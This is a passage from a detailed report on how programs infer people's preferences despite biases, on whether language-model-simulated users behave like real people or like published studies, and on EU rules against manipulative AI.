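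On this measure, no continuous human model guarantees that a small error in predicted behaviour leads to only a small error in inferred preferences. For example, in the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, someone who values option a over option b by 0.01 picks option a 50.25% of the time, and someone who values option b over option a by the same amount picks option a 49.75% of the time. A model that is off by half a percentage point can therefore get the preference backwards.

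Such a mistake does little harm if the person really is almost indifferent. But people may also choose nearly at random because the options confuse them, as when they compare two long legal documents. They might still care a great deal about the outcome, and then the same mistake would do a lot of harm.

Errors about discounting can do more damage. Skalse and Abate prove that if a program has the discount factor even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5, a level at which the inferred preferences are almost unrelated to the true ones. In an invented example, a client values money tomorrow at 99% of money today, so paying $9,900 now to receive $10,000 tomorrow leaves her even. She accepts because the deal includes a gift worth $5 to her. A program that assumes 98% calculates that she loses $100 on the exchange, so it infers that the gift is worth at least $100 to her. With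 larger sums, an even smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for programs that are slightly wrong about what people expect their actions to lead to.

These results describe the worst case over every possible set of preferences. A program that considers only a few plausible sets may avoid the problem if the true preferences are among them. That largely explains why the experiments of Hong and colleagues, where a single number was unknown, had different results. The result about discounting also requires that actions affect what happens later, so it doesn't apply to a rater who compares two chatbot answers. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the result extends to hyperbolic discounting, the kind psychologists study most.

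An error in β, by contrast, doesn't change the ranking. Skalse and Abate showed in their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a wrong β multiplies all the inferred values by the same factor. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rule. If people choose twice as consistently as the program assumes, the values it infers are twice as large as the true ones.

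This holds only when one β covers every choice. Horter and colleagues' method gives each comparison its own β, so a mistake in those values changes which choices count. It also fails to hold when the program weighs a bias against another explanation. In the coin-toss example, increasing β from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers the chance of a real reason from 22% to 20% if λ is 2.25, but raises it from 43% to 57% if λ is 1.2.

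The standard model for learning from comparisons between chatbot answers can get raters' average preference backwards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers, two of one kind (a and b) and two of another (c and d). Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this circle, but the standard model has to assign scores anyway. The average log-odds across all comparisons between the two kinds, with common answers counting for more, favour a and b, while the best-fitting scores favour c and d. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. The example is artificial, and its model of human raters is badly wrong.

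A program can also know exactly how people choose and still be wrong about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

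In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, such mistakes usually made no difference to what the robot did, and the researchers prove that some kinds cancel out on average. The worst results came when the robot's model of the person's choices included an excellent option that the person didn't have and omitted one that the person did have. Suppose a client's pension plan offers only a medium-fee fund and a high-fee fund, and she picks the medium-fee one. If the program assumes the alternative was a low-fee fund, it will infer that she likes paying fees.

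### Does the kind of bias matter more than its size?

Replication projects often confirm the direction of an effect but not its size. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulations to test whether knowing the direction without the size is good enough for preference learning. Simulation was hard to avoid, because scoring a program on real people would require knowing what those people want, and any way of finding out would rely on another assumption about bias.

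Researchers simulated people who departed from perfect choice in eight ways, including random error, optimism, short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting and loss aversion. Each simulated person acted in small random worlds with 64 possible sets of preferences. A program that treated a biased person's choices as merely noisy could infer their preferences less accurately than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting guess.

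In many cases, the program did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. It also did better when it correctly assumed that a person was short-sighted but got the form wrong, for example by assuming that she discounted later rewards steeply when she ignored everything beyond a few steps.

This supports using findings whose direction has replicated even if their size is uncertain. But each simulated person had only one bias, and the program modeled the right general kind. Real people have several biases, and a developer who models the wrong one doesn't get that benefit. Modeling the right kind isn't always enough either, since both models in the coin-toss example are of loss aversion and they lead to opposite advice.

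Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can reveal more about what they want than perfectly rational ones, as long as the program models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, the program watched a car merge into traffic and had to work out which of four sets of preferences the driver had. Drivers who planned well ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, but short-sighted drivers would leave the road to overtake the car in front if they cared a lot about speed. The program gave the true preferences a probability of about 50% after watching the most short-sighted drivers, but only 25%, no better than guessing, after watching those who planned furthest ahead.

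Random errors in a person's choices can also help show how strongly they prefer one option to another, because errors are rarer when the difference between the options is large. If the person always picked the better option, their choices would show only which one they preferred.

Every bias tested in the random worlds improved inference at some strength, except loss aversion as it was modeled there. So for the investment program, loss aversion is mainly a problem to correct for. To benefit from any bias, rather than just limit the damage, a program still needs a precise model of it.

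### Can a program learn the bias instead?

If published estimates are unreliable, a program might try to learn people's biases from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that this can't work without further assumptions takes little mathematics. They divide a person into preferences and a planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. Whatever someone does, three accounts fit it perfectly:

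- She wants nothing in particular, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and her planner is perfect.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the worst action.

Favouring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these accounts take only slightly longer to write down than the behaviour itself. A realistic account is much longer because it has to describe the biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are most prone to it. And any realistic account has a reversed version of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and plans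 against their own wants.

Nobody has precisely defined a realistic account, so the claim that it must be more complicated is a conjecture, but the proof itself is not in doubt. To infer preferences, a program needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing well.

Shah and colleagues tested how much a program has to assume about people's planning before it can infer their preferences. They simulated 12 people moving around grids with good and bad squares. Some were short-sighted, impatient or wrong about the risk of slipping, and half also made random errors. All versions of the program used the same kind of neural network to imitate a person's planning, but they made different assumptions about that planning. The scores are the share of the available reward that the program could collect by acting on the preferences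 it had inferred. The last column shows how often, in new grids, it correctly predicted the moves of the one simulated person who made no errors.

| What the program assumed | Reward collected (average for all 12) | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People choose perfectly | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| People choose well apart from random error | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| People plan alike across tasks, and some of their goals are known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
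| People plan alike across tasks and are close to the best | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| People plan alike across tasks, and nothing else | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The program in the last row predicted behaviour best but was by far the worst at inferring what people wanted. A developer who judged these programs only by their predictions would have chosen it. It scored 2.6% for each of the 12 people, which suggests that the goals it inferred had nothing to do with them. The network had probably learned to reproduce people's moves without using the goals, much like the planner in the first of Armstrong and Mindermann's three accounts.

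Learning worked once the program had some known goals or could assume near-best choices, but the network's poor planning limited the results. For the simulated person who made no errors, an exact calculation collected 98.1% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the learned versions. The exact calculation assumed that people's choices were close to perfect. It still collected 87% to 99% for the biased people who made no random errors, but only about 9% for two of the biased people who did. In this test, ignoring random error did more harm than ignoring bias. The simulated people were simple, and their goal of reaching good squares is easy to infer from where they end up. Inferring someone's appetite for risk from the bets they turn down is much harder.

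Later work has mostly aimed to learn one kind of error at a time. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer from people's actions what they pay attention to, which could help when people never noticed some of their options. This is less ambitious than learning the whole planner, and it relies on psychologists being right that attention is limited in roughly the way the model assumes.

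Biechy and colleagues confirmed in simulations that watching a user's choices can achieve little when the user's misperception is fixed. They used three methods, one of them designed to be the best possible, to tell biased users from unbiased ones by their choices, and each was right 50% of the time. They also showed why leaving users alone can harm them. In one simulation, people with confirmation bias often settled permanently on a poor option because they reinterpreted its failures as successes. After 1,000 choices, they had lost 17 times as much as unbiased people.

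### Several models, direct questions and better choices

Using several human models makes the program less confident in any one of them. In the coin-toss example, the mixture gave 29%, while the single models gave 22% and 43%. But more data don't always improve the mixture. If two models predict the same behaviour, their relative weights never change, so a poor starting weight is permanent. If they predict different behaviour, the weight shifts towards the better predictor, which may be worse at inferring preferences, as happened in Shah and colleagues' simulations.

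The program could also ask the client whether she has a particular reason to avoid losing $100. Suppose 80% of the people who have a reason say so, and 10% of those who don't have one give a reason anyway. Or the program could offer her a bet that pays $400 for heads and still costs $100 for tails. Someone with a λ of 2.25 and no other reason would refuse that bet only about 1% of the time, while someone who can't afford to lose $100 would still refuse it, say, 95% of the time.

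| What the program knows | Chance of a real reason if λ is 2.25 | If λ is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| She refused the first bet | 22% | 43% |
| She also says she has a reason | 69% | 86% |
| She also says she has no reason | 6% | 14% |
| She also refuses the $400 bet | 95% | Over 99% |
| She also accepts the $400 bet | 1% | 4% |

After any of these follow-ups, both values of λ lead to the same advice. One well-chosen question can settle the advice when years of research on the average λ might not, because the program needs information about this client rather than the average person.

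Both follow-ups have weaknesses. The answer to a direct question may depend on its wording, and people don't always know why they refused. Interpreting the second bet relies on the assumption that nobody is extremely loss averse. A client with a λ of 5 would refuse it 92% of the time even if she had no other reason to, and the program would wrongly infer that she had one. Including larger values of λ in the program's mixture could guard against this.

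Choosing the right question matters more than asking many questions. Suppose the program must determine whether a client who refuses the original bet 87% of the time has a λ of 2.25, or a λ of 1.2 and an extra reluctance worth $52.50. Both explanations predict exactly 87%, so offering the same bet a thousand times would not distinguish them. If the program doubles the stakes, to a gain of $300 or a loss of $200, the effect of loss aversion doubles but the fixed reluctance does not. The first explanation then predicts that she refuses 98% of the time, and the second predicts 75%. About 8 to 15 answers to the larger bet would typically be enough to favour the right explanation by 20 to 1.

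Researchers call this active learning, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes a way to choose questions when earlier answers leave someone's preferences unclear. Active learning suits findings with a mixed replication record, because a developer who can't tell which of two published estimates applies to the system's users can look for questions where the estimates predict different choices. But the questions may change what they measure. If the range of gains and losses on offer affects how loss averse people appear, as Walasek and Stewart found, a series of unusual bets may give a λ that doesn't apply to the client's ordinary decisions.

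No bet can settle whether her loss aversion is a mistake, either. To find out, the program would have to explain the consequences to her, ask which choice she would stand by, and treat her considered answer as the better guide. Relying on her answer is also a normative assumption, but she can see it and object to it.

Some biases are harder to expose with questions because people don't know that they misperceive the results of their choices. Biechy and colleagues' test for confirmation bias makes an option fail on purpose. In simulations, it took 16 failures in a row to reliably tell biased users from unbiased ones. A gentler version, which intervened only when users picked the option themselves, took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced about 10 failures on average. Either version would drive real users away, and neither works on someone who fails to notice some successes, however confident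 that person is.

Biechy and colleagues conclude that developers should never fabricate outcomes, and should run such tests only when the stakes are low, the user has agreed, and the evidence shown is real. The investment program can meet these conditions by telling the client that the $400 bet is hypothetical and explaining the purpose of the question.

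## Whether simulated users behave like people or like published studies

The makers of an investment program could test a question about a hypothetical $400 bet on simulated clients before asking real ones. The test would help only if a language model prompted to act as a client answers as real clients do. A simulated client might refuse the bet because real clients would, or because its training text includes articles about loss aversion that describe people refusing such bets.

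Effects that failed to replicate are a better test of whether simulated users behave like people or like published studies, because both possibilities predict the same result when an effect is real and accurately measured. A 1998 study reported that people did better on a quiz after imagining being a professor, but when thousands of people were later tested, they did no better. If simulated users do better, they are matching the 1998 study rather than how people behave.

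The difficulty is that training text also covers the failed replications. A model that shows no effect may have learned how people behave, or it may have learned that this particular finding collapsed. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time may show no effect of anything. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs several kinds of effect:

| What drives the simulated answers | Effects that replicated | Famous effects that failed | Effects nobody has published |
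|---|---|---|---|
| How people behave | Right size | None | Right size |
| Reports of the original studies | Published size, often too large | Published size | Unreliable |
| Reports of the originals and the replications | About right | None | Unreliable |
| Almost no variation in the answers | None, or far too large | None, or far too large | None, or far too large |

### A test with five failed effects

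*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would reproduce 14 findings from *Many Labs 2*. Nine of these had replicated with people and five had not. The study used GPT-4o and three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and collected 1,000 responses for each experimental condition. A simulated replication counted as successful if it produced a significant effect in the original direction, the standard *Many Labs 2* applied to people.

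They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Among the runs that produced usable answers for at least ten studies, Mistral did best, at a temperature of 1.0. In that run, it reproduced five of the seven real effects and only one of the four failed effects. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real effects it reproduced (five of seven) with the share of reproduced effects that were real (five of six), was 0.77.

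However, a rule that called every study replicable would score 0.78 on the same 11 studies, classifying seven correctly to Mistral's eight. Mistral's score was also the best of many combinations of model and temperature, so it overstates how well Mistral would do on new studies. With so few failed effects, luck matters a great deal. A simulator that reproduced each effect with 50% probability would avoid reproducing at least three out of four failed effects 31% of the time. Even avoiding all five would prove little, because a simulator that reproduces each failed effect with 45% probability has a 5% chance of doing that.

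GPT-4o's results fit the worry better. At a temperature of 1.0, it reproduced three of the failed effects and only two of the six real ones. One of those failed effects came from a 2001 study in which people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. More of them picked the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting what they chose than when they were certain to get it. *Many Labs 2* found the opposite, but GPT-4o showed the original pattern at all three temperatures. It could have learned the pattern from accounts of the study or from other writing about romance and money, and the test can't distinguish between these two sources.

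Some of the apparent successes came from models giving the same answer every time. Saynova and colleagues couldn't calculate an effect in those cases, so they counted the study as a failed replication. This happened with Mistral in most of the studies at a temperature of 0.1. Mistral avoided the failed effects but also missed seven of the nine real ones.

Low variation can also produce very large values of Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If two groups of people average 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, d is 0.67. If a model gives the same averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, d is 10. The largest simulated effect was 21.6, whereas no effect in *Many Labs 2* was above 2.

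Changing the temperature even reversed some results. In one study, people thought a teacher was more likely to call on them if they had not prepared for class. GPT-4o showed this effect at a temperature of 0.5 (d = 0.18) and the opposite effect at 1.0 (d = −0.17). Both effects were statistically significant, so a developer who tried only one setting would have no sign that the result depended on temperature.

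### Larger comparisons

Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou ran a much larger comparison, covering 156 scenario-based experiments in psychology and management. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report that the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, add that GPT-4 reproduced only 46% to 63% of interaction effects, in which one factor changes the influence of another, and that simulated effects were often larger than human ones.

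If the 81% and the 83% applied to the same model, it would produce a significant result about as often when people had shown no significant effect as when they had. Its significant results would then be almost no evidence that people show the effect. Some of the original null results may have been false negatives, but these are unlikely to explain most of the 83%.

It is also unclear whether 81% is a good score, because it measures agreement with published results. When SCORE's teams tested published claims with new data, only about half replicated. A simulator that behaved exactly like people would therefore fail to reproduce many published effects, and this kind of test would count each failure as an error, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better simulator. The 81% doesn't prove that the models were repeating published findings, since scenario experiments may replicate better than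 most and simulated answers with little variation easily reach significance.

Preregistered experiments are a fairer comparison because researchers have less freedom to select their results. For *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 of them, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants from representative American samples. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in an earlier version of the work, *AI Forecasting*. Accuracy stayed high for studies that were still unpublished, which GPT-4 could not have learned about in training. This is the best evidence that a model can learn something general about how people respond, beyond the results of particular studies.

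But a high correlation doesn't mean that the simulated effects are the right size. If the effects measured in people were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the simulated effects were 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, the correlation would be perfect even though every simulated effect was three times too large. Hullman and colleagues note that GPT-4 overestimated the effects in these experiments. A developer could reasonably use such a simulator to decide which of ten reminders to test first, but not to estimate how many users a reminder would persuade.

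Newer models may exaggerate less. Hoq and Weninger used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. After allowing for people's politics, the label explained about 0.3% of the variation in their ratings. In the simulated ratings, it explained 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 0.1% for Gemma 2 9B, but 16.8% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5.2 also came close to matching the gap between people's ratings of headlines that suited their politics and headlines that suited the other side. This was only one experiment, but it shows that simulated users don't always exaggerate.

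### Errors that come from neither people nor papers

Models also make errors that have no obvious source in psychology. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. People often show omission bias, a preference for letting harm happen over causing it, and the models showed it more strongly. In a second study, with 490 people, most of the models, but not the people, also tended to answer "no" whatever the question. Such a model would say no to both "Would you report your colleague?" and "Would you keep quiet about your colleague?", which is contradictory. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models showed both tendencies in more realistic dilemmas too, where people showed neither.

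A team that used these models to test a consent screen could conclude that users dislike sharing data when the models only tend to avoid answering "yes". Asking every question in both directions would reveal this bias.

Simulated people can also be too similar to one another. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had three models play the seller in 60 rounds of an auction, with 40 simulated sellers per model. Each seller set a reserve price, the lowest bid it would accept. Average profits were nearly the same for people (32.8 per round) and models (33.0 to 34.5), but people's reserve prices had a standard deviation of 23, compared with 8 to 12 for the models. When the researchers gave the models records of real people's earlier choices, the models' prices varied more, but still less than people's. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports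 a similar problem in nine experiments on business operations, where the larger models reproduced the results of most hypothesis tests but not the distribution of people's answers.

For many products, the distribution of a bias across users matters more than its average. If half of all clients are loss averse and half are not, a simulator in which everyone is slightly loss averse could match the average without representing any actual client.

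### CoBRA: setting the amount of bias

Some researchers use the classic experiments to build simulated people as well as to test them. *CoBRA* lets a researcher choose how biased a simulated person should be, on a scale from 0 to 4. The model answers multiple-choice questions based on a classic experiment, with the most biased option worth 4 points and the least biased worth 0. If it picks the five options with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5%, starting with the most biased, its score on that question is:

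0.40 × 4 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.95

The program averages this over many versions of the question. If the researcher wanted 2.6, the program then adjusts the model and measures again. It can change the prompt, alter the model's internal activity while the model answers, or retrain the model.

CoBRA works well as a way of controlling models. Describing a person in words had given inconsistent results. In a pilot with four models, GPT-4o-mini was the only one whose simulated economist was both less prone to framing than its simulated shopkeeper and clearly different from the model with no description. With CoBRA's controls, different models behaved much more alike. Settings that increased the framing effect in questions about insurance also increased it in the disease problem.

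Whether the result resembles a person depends partly on the experiments. CoBRA lists replicability among its reasons for choosing them, but their records vary:

| Experiment | What the model has to do | Record with people |
|---|---|---|
| Milgram's obedience experiments | Rate a geophysicist's claim that the Earth is flat | A partial repeat in 2009 found similar obedience |
| Stanford prison experiment | Decide, as a guard, how to treat rebellious prisoners | No control group; a later prison study turned out differently |
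| Asch's line experiment | Rate the flat-Earth claim when everyone else in the room agrees with it | Replicated many times; strength varies by country and period |
| Hotel towels | Respond to the news that 75% of guests reuse their towels | Mixed; probably a small effect |
| Wason's card task | Choose which cards to turn over to test a rule | Very reliable, but may not show confirmation bias |
| Biased reading of evidence | Choose among articles about the death penalty | People do favour agreeable evidence; claims that mixed evidence drives them further apart have held up less well |
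| Disease problem | Choose between "save 200" and "400 people dying" | Replicated; size varies widely |
| Investment and insurance | Choose between two descriptions of the same insurance decision | The 1979 choice patterns replicated |

The prison experiment is the weakest choice. In 2019, Thibault Le Texier published archival evidence that the organisers had coached the guards, so the guards' cruelty is poor evidence of what authority alone does to people. In a later prison study by Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, the guards were reluctant to use their power. The towel experiment has a better record. The original 2008 study reported that towel reuse rose from 35% to 44% when a sign said most guests reused theirs. Gerd Bohner and Lena Schlüter later found no such advantage in German hotels, but a pooled analysis of the available studies still favoured a small effect.

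A good replication record also may not carry over to CoBRA's version of an experiment. Milgram's participants obeyed orders to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks, while CoBRA's version involves rating a claim about the shape of the Earth, with no order and no victim. The disease problem has changed even more. CoBRA's example shows both wordings at once, whereas each of the original participants saw only one. Its two options, saving 200 of 600 people and letting 400 die, are the same outcome, and neither is a gamble. Decades of replications of the original therefore provide little evidence of how people would answer this question.

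The scale also has no human reference point. The main tests compare models with one another and with the level the researcher requested, but not with people who answered the same questions. A researcher who requests a level of 2.6 can't tell whether it is typical of people or whether anyone would score it.

### Is the emotional-contagion demonstration circular?

CoBRA's main demonstration simulates an experiment on emotional contagion, the spread of moods from one person to another. The researchers made five versions of a simulated person with different levels of the bandwagon effect, the tendency to do what others do. Each version saw between 0 and 15 gloomy posts written by language models, then wrote its own post. A separate program scored how negative that post was. The stronger the bandwagon setting, the more negative the gloomy posts made the simulated person's own post. According to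 CoBRA, this validates a classic finding of social science.

The demonstration is close to circular as evidence about people. The researchers made a model more likely to follow others and then found that it followed others' moods. The result would have been much the same whether or not people who conform more also pick up others' moods more easily.

It is still a useful test of the tool. The researchers had set the bias with multiple-choice questions, and the setting might not have affected free writing. When they simply told the model how much bandwagon effect to have, the results for different levels overlapped and followed no consistent order.

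To learn about people, researchers would have to measure conformity in real users, show them the same posts and compare their responses with the simulated ones. The simulated effect might then look much too strong. In the original experiment, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, and the largest effect on what they wrote was only about d = 0.02. CoBRA acknowledges that simulations are not in themselves evidence about how human minds work. It also warns that researchers could adjust the bias until they get the result they want, and advises them to fix the settings in advance.

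### HumanStudy-Bench: scoring models on effects that held up

Three of CoBRA's creators also worked on HumanStudy-Bench, which does more than CoBRA to account for replication. Liu and colleagues rebuilt 12 published studies for language models and scored only hypotheses that later human research supports, leaving out those with mixed or contrary results. Closely matched tests directly supported 21 of these 45 hypotheses. For the other 24, later research supported only the broader effect.

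HumanStudy-Bench gives each simulator two scores. The Probability Alignment Score measures agreement about whether an effect exists and in which direction. From the human data, the program calculates the probabilities that the effect is positive, negative or absent, and it does the same for the simulated data. It then multiplies the matching probabilities and adds them up:

score = (human positive × simulated positive) + (human negative × simulated negative) + (human absent × simulated absent)

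Suppose the human data give probabilities of 0.98, 0 and 0.02, and the simulated data give 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. The score is 0.686 + 0 + 0.005, or about 0.69. This score is the probability that people and the simulator really agree, given the evidence from both.

The Effect Consistency Score measures agreement about size:

score = 1 − (average squared difference between simulated and human effects) / (the difference expected if the two were unrelated)

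A perfect match scores 1, and effects with no relation to the human ones score about 0. Unlike a correlation, this score falls when a simulator exaggerates effects. The simulator in the earlier example, which tripled every effect, had a perfect correlation, but its Effect Consistency Score would be only 0.18.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, each with four ways of describing the simulated person. A benchmark for comparison comes from imaginary human repeats of every study, in which the published effects are exactly right and results differ only by chance:

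| | Best simulator | Imaginary human repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on existence and direction | 0.589 | 0.848 |
| Agreement on size | 0.292 | 0.972 |

When people had shown an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Even when the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size. The simulations exaggerated effects more often than they understated them. In one understated case, students had rated their own comfort with campus drinking 1.71 points below their peers' comfort, while the typical simulated gap was 0.63.

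These results don't fit the idea that models simply act out famous papers. Framing is among the best-known effects in psychology, but most of the simulated groups preferred the certain option under both wordings. A model may have trained on many accounts of an experiment and still not respond as the participants did. The ten models were mostly small or inexpensive ones, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest current models might match human responses more closely.

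Describing the simulated person in more detail helped only a little. An instruction to act as a human participant improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and reduced it on 15 others. Adding age, gender and education raised the average direction score by 0.034, and also adding a life story made almost no further difference on average.

HumanStudy-Bench leaves out effects that failed to replicate, so a model that imitated papers rather than people would lose no points for reproducing false findings. The benchmark uses later studies to choose which hypotheses count, but its size score still compares models with the original estimates. Later estimates of framing, for example, are smaller than the original, so a simulator that matched them would lose points. The score of 0.972 for an imaginary human repeat also assumes that the published effects are correct, so a repeat with real people would probably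 score lower.

### Models trained on people's choices

Training a model on individual participants' answers can reduce its dependence on published conclusions. If an effect failed to appear in an experiment, the answers will show that, whatever the paper claimed. Centaur, the model trained on more than 10 million human choices, is the best-known example. Its developers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, and said the result could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

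Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, with 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. They found that in studies the model had never seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than before the extra training. This addresses the lack of variation directly, since the aim is to match the whole range of answers and not just the average.

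*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a model trained partly on 63 of the studies that Cui, Li and Zhou collected. The dataset contains published summary statistics, and the researchers generated virtual respondents for training. If these respondents reproduce the published averages, they also reproduce any exaggeration in them, and the model will learn the exaggerated effects as though people had shown them.

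Even real responses may not teach a model to handle new questions. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 moral scenarios on which earlier work had found close agreement between people and GPT-3.5. They changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed but most of the text did not. Then 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. These are three of the scenarios, with average ratings before and after the change:

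| Change in wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him becomes to "shave" him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Setting traps for "stray cats" becomes for "rats" | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |
| Campaigning to free "wrongfully" convicted prisoners becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded ones, the correlation fell to 0.61 for Centaur and 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini. The rewording shifted people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, Centaur's by 1.25 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Centaur did no better than the Llama model it came from, so training on human choices hadn't helped with this task.

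The evidence against Centaur is weaker than the evidence against GPT-4o-mini. Schröder and colleagues also correlated ratings of the reworded scenarios with ratings of the originals. The correlation was 0.54 for people, 0.83 for Centaur and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. Centaur's difference from people was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although a separate test did find that it responded differently. All four models are now old, and a current one may be much less likely to miss the difference between "shame" and "shave". But the test shows that a correlation of 0.97 on familiar questions does not guarantee a close match on slightly different ones.

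### How to validate a simulated user

How much validation a simulator needs depends on what it is used for. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated participants only to find badly worded survey questions. If they interpret a question in several incompatible ways, the researcher can see that it is ambiguous and rewrite it, even if no real person would answer as the simulated participants did. A developer who wants to know how many clients will accept a bet needs much stronger evidence that the simulated clients behave like real ones.

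The strongest evidence is new data from the people who will use the system. Hullman and colleagues warn against checking a simulator on one task and then trusting it on a related one, because nothing guarantees that its errors stay the same. They prefer statistical calibration, which uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one:

estimate = simulated average for everyone + (human average − simulated average for the same people)

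Suppose a simulation of 10,000 users predicts that 90% will keep a preselected privacy setting. The developer then tests 400 real users and finds that 68% keep it, while the simulation predicted 88% for them. The simulation was 20 points too high for the real users, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 20, or 70%. If the simulation overestimates the effect of defaults because published studies do, this correction removes that error. It works only if the 400 are a random sample of the population that the simulation represents.

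The simulation adds precision only if it predicts individual answers well. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) calculate when several such methods help. With a very large simulated sample and the best weighting, a correlation of 0.5 between real and simulated answers makes 400 people as informative as about 533. A correlation of 0.2 makes them only as informative as about 417, so it would probably be simpler to recruit 17 more people.

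A developer should also test the simulator on effects it could not have learned about in training. These can come from experiments finished after the model's training data ends, or from unpublished studies of the developer's own users. If the effect is famous, new materials help. An early study of simulated participants, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022), used newly written general-knowledge questions and a new obedience scenario in place of Milgram's. The questions revealed an unexpected flaw in some of the larger models, whose answers were far more accurate than those a crowd of real people would give.

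Finally, the test needs null effects as controls. Some can come from large replications that found no effect, such as one in which naming a phone P97 rather than P17 hardly changed people's sales forecasts. But the model's training data may include those results, so the developer should also add changes that no paper has discussed, such as a different reference number at the top of the page, and confirm with real users that they make no difference. Thirty controls would be far more informative than five. A simulator that showed false effects in 10% of cases would have only about a 4% chance of passing all 30.

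The developer should judge these controls by effect size rather than statistical significance. With 10,000 simulated users in each group, a difference of d = 0.03 is significant, although it would rarely matter in practice. A sensible rule would be to choose a limit in advance, such as d = 0.10, and require the simulator to stay below it on the null effects and within the human prediction interval on the real ones. The simulator should pass at several temperatures and wordings, because passing at only one setting may be luck.

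## Persuasion safeguards: naming techniques or measuring effects

A developer who has tested a chatbot on simulated users still has to decide what it must not do to real ones. The developer can forbid specific techniques, such as flashing hidden images or exploiting a known bias. Another option is to measure whether people who talk to the chatbot change their beliefs or choices, and by how much. Measuring effects relies less on psychology, but it detects only the changes someone thought to measure.

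### What EU law forbids

The most important legal rule of this kind is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act. It bars companies from selling or using certain AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies if the system's objective or effect is "materially distorting" people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes someone "significant harm" or is reasonably likely to.

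The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the ban, which are not binding, as Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, reports. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the main terms mean roughly this:

- Subliminal techniques work below awareness. Examples are images flashed too quickly to notice and quiet messages masked by other sounds.
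- Purposefully manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence.
- Material distortion is a substantial effect that undermines free choice and goes beyond lawful persuasion. A minor influence doesn't count.
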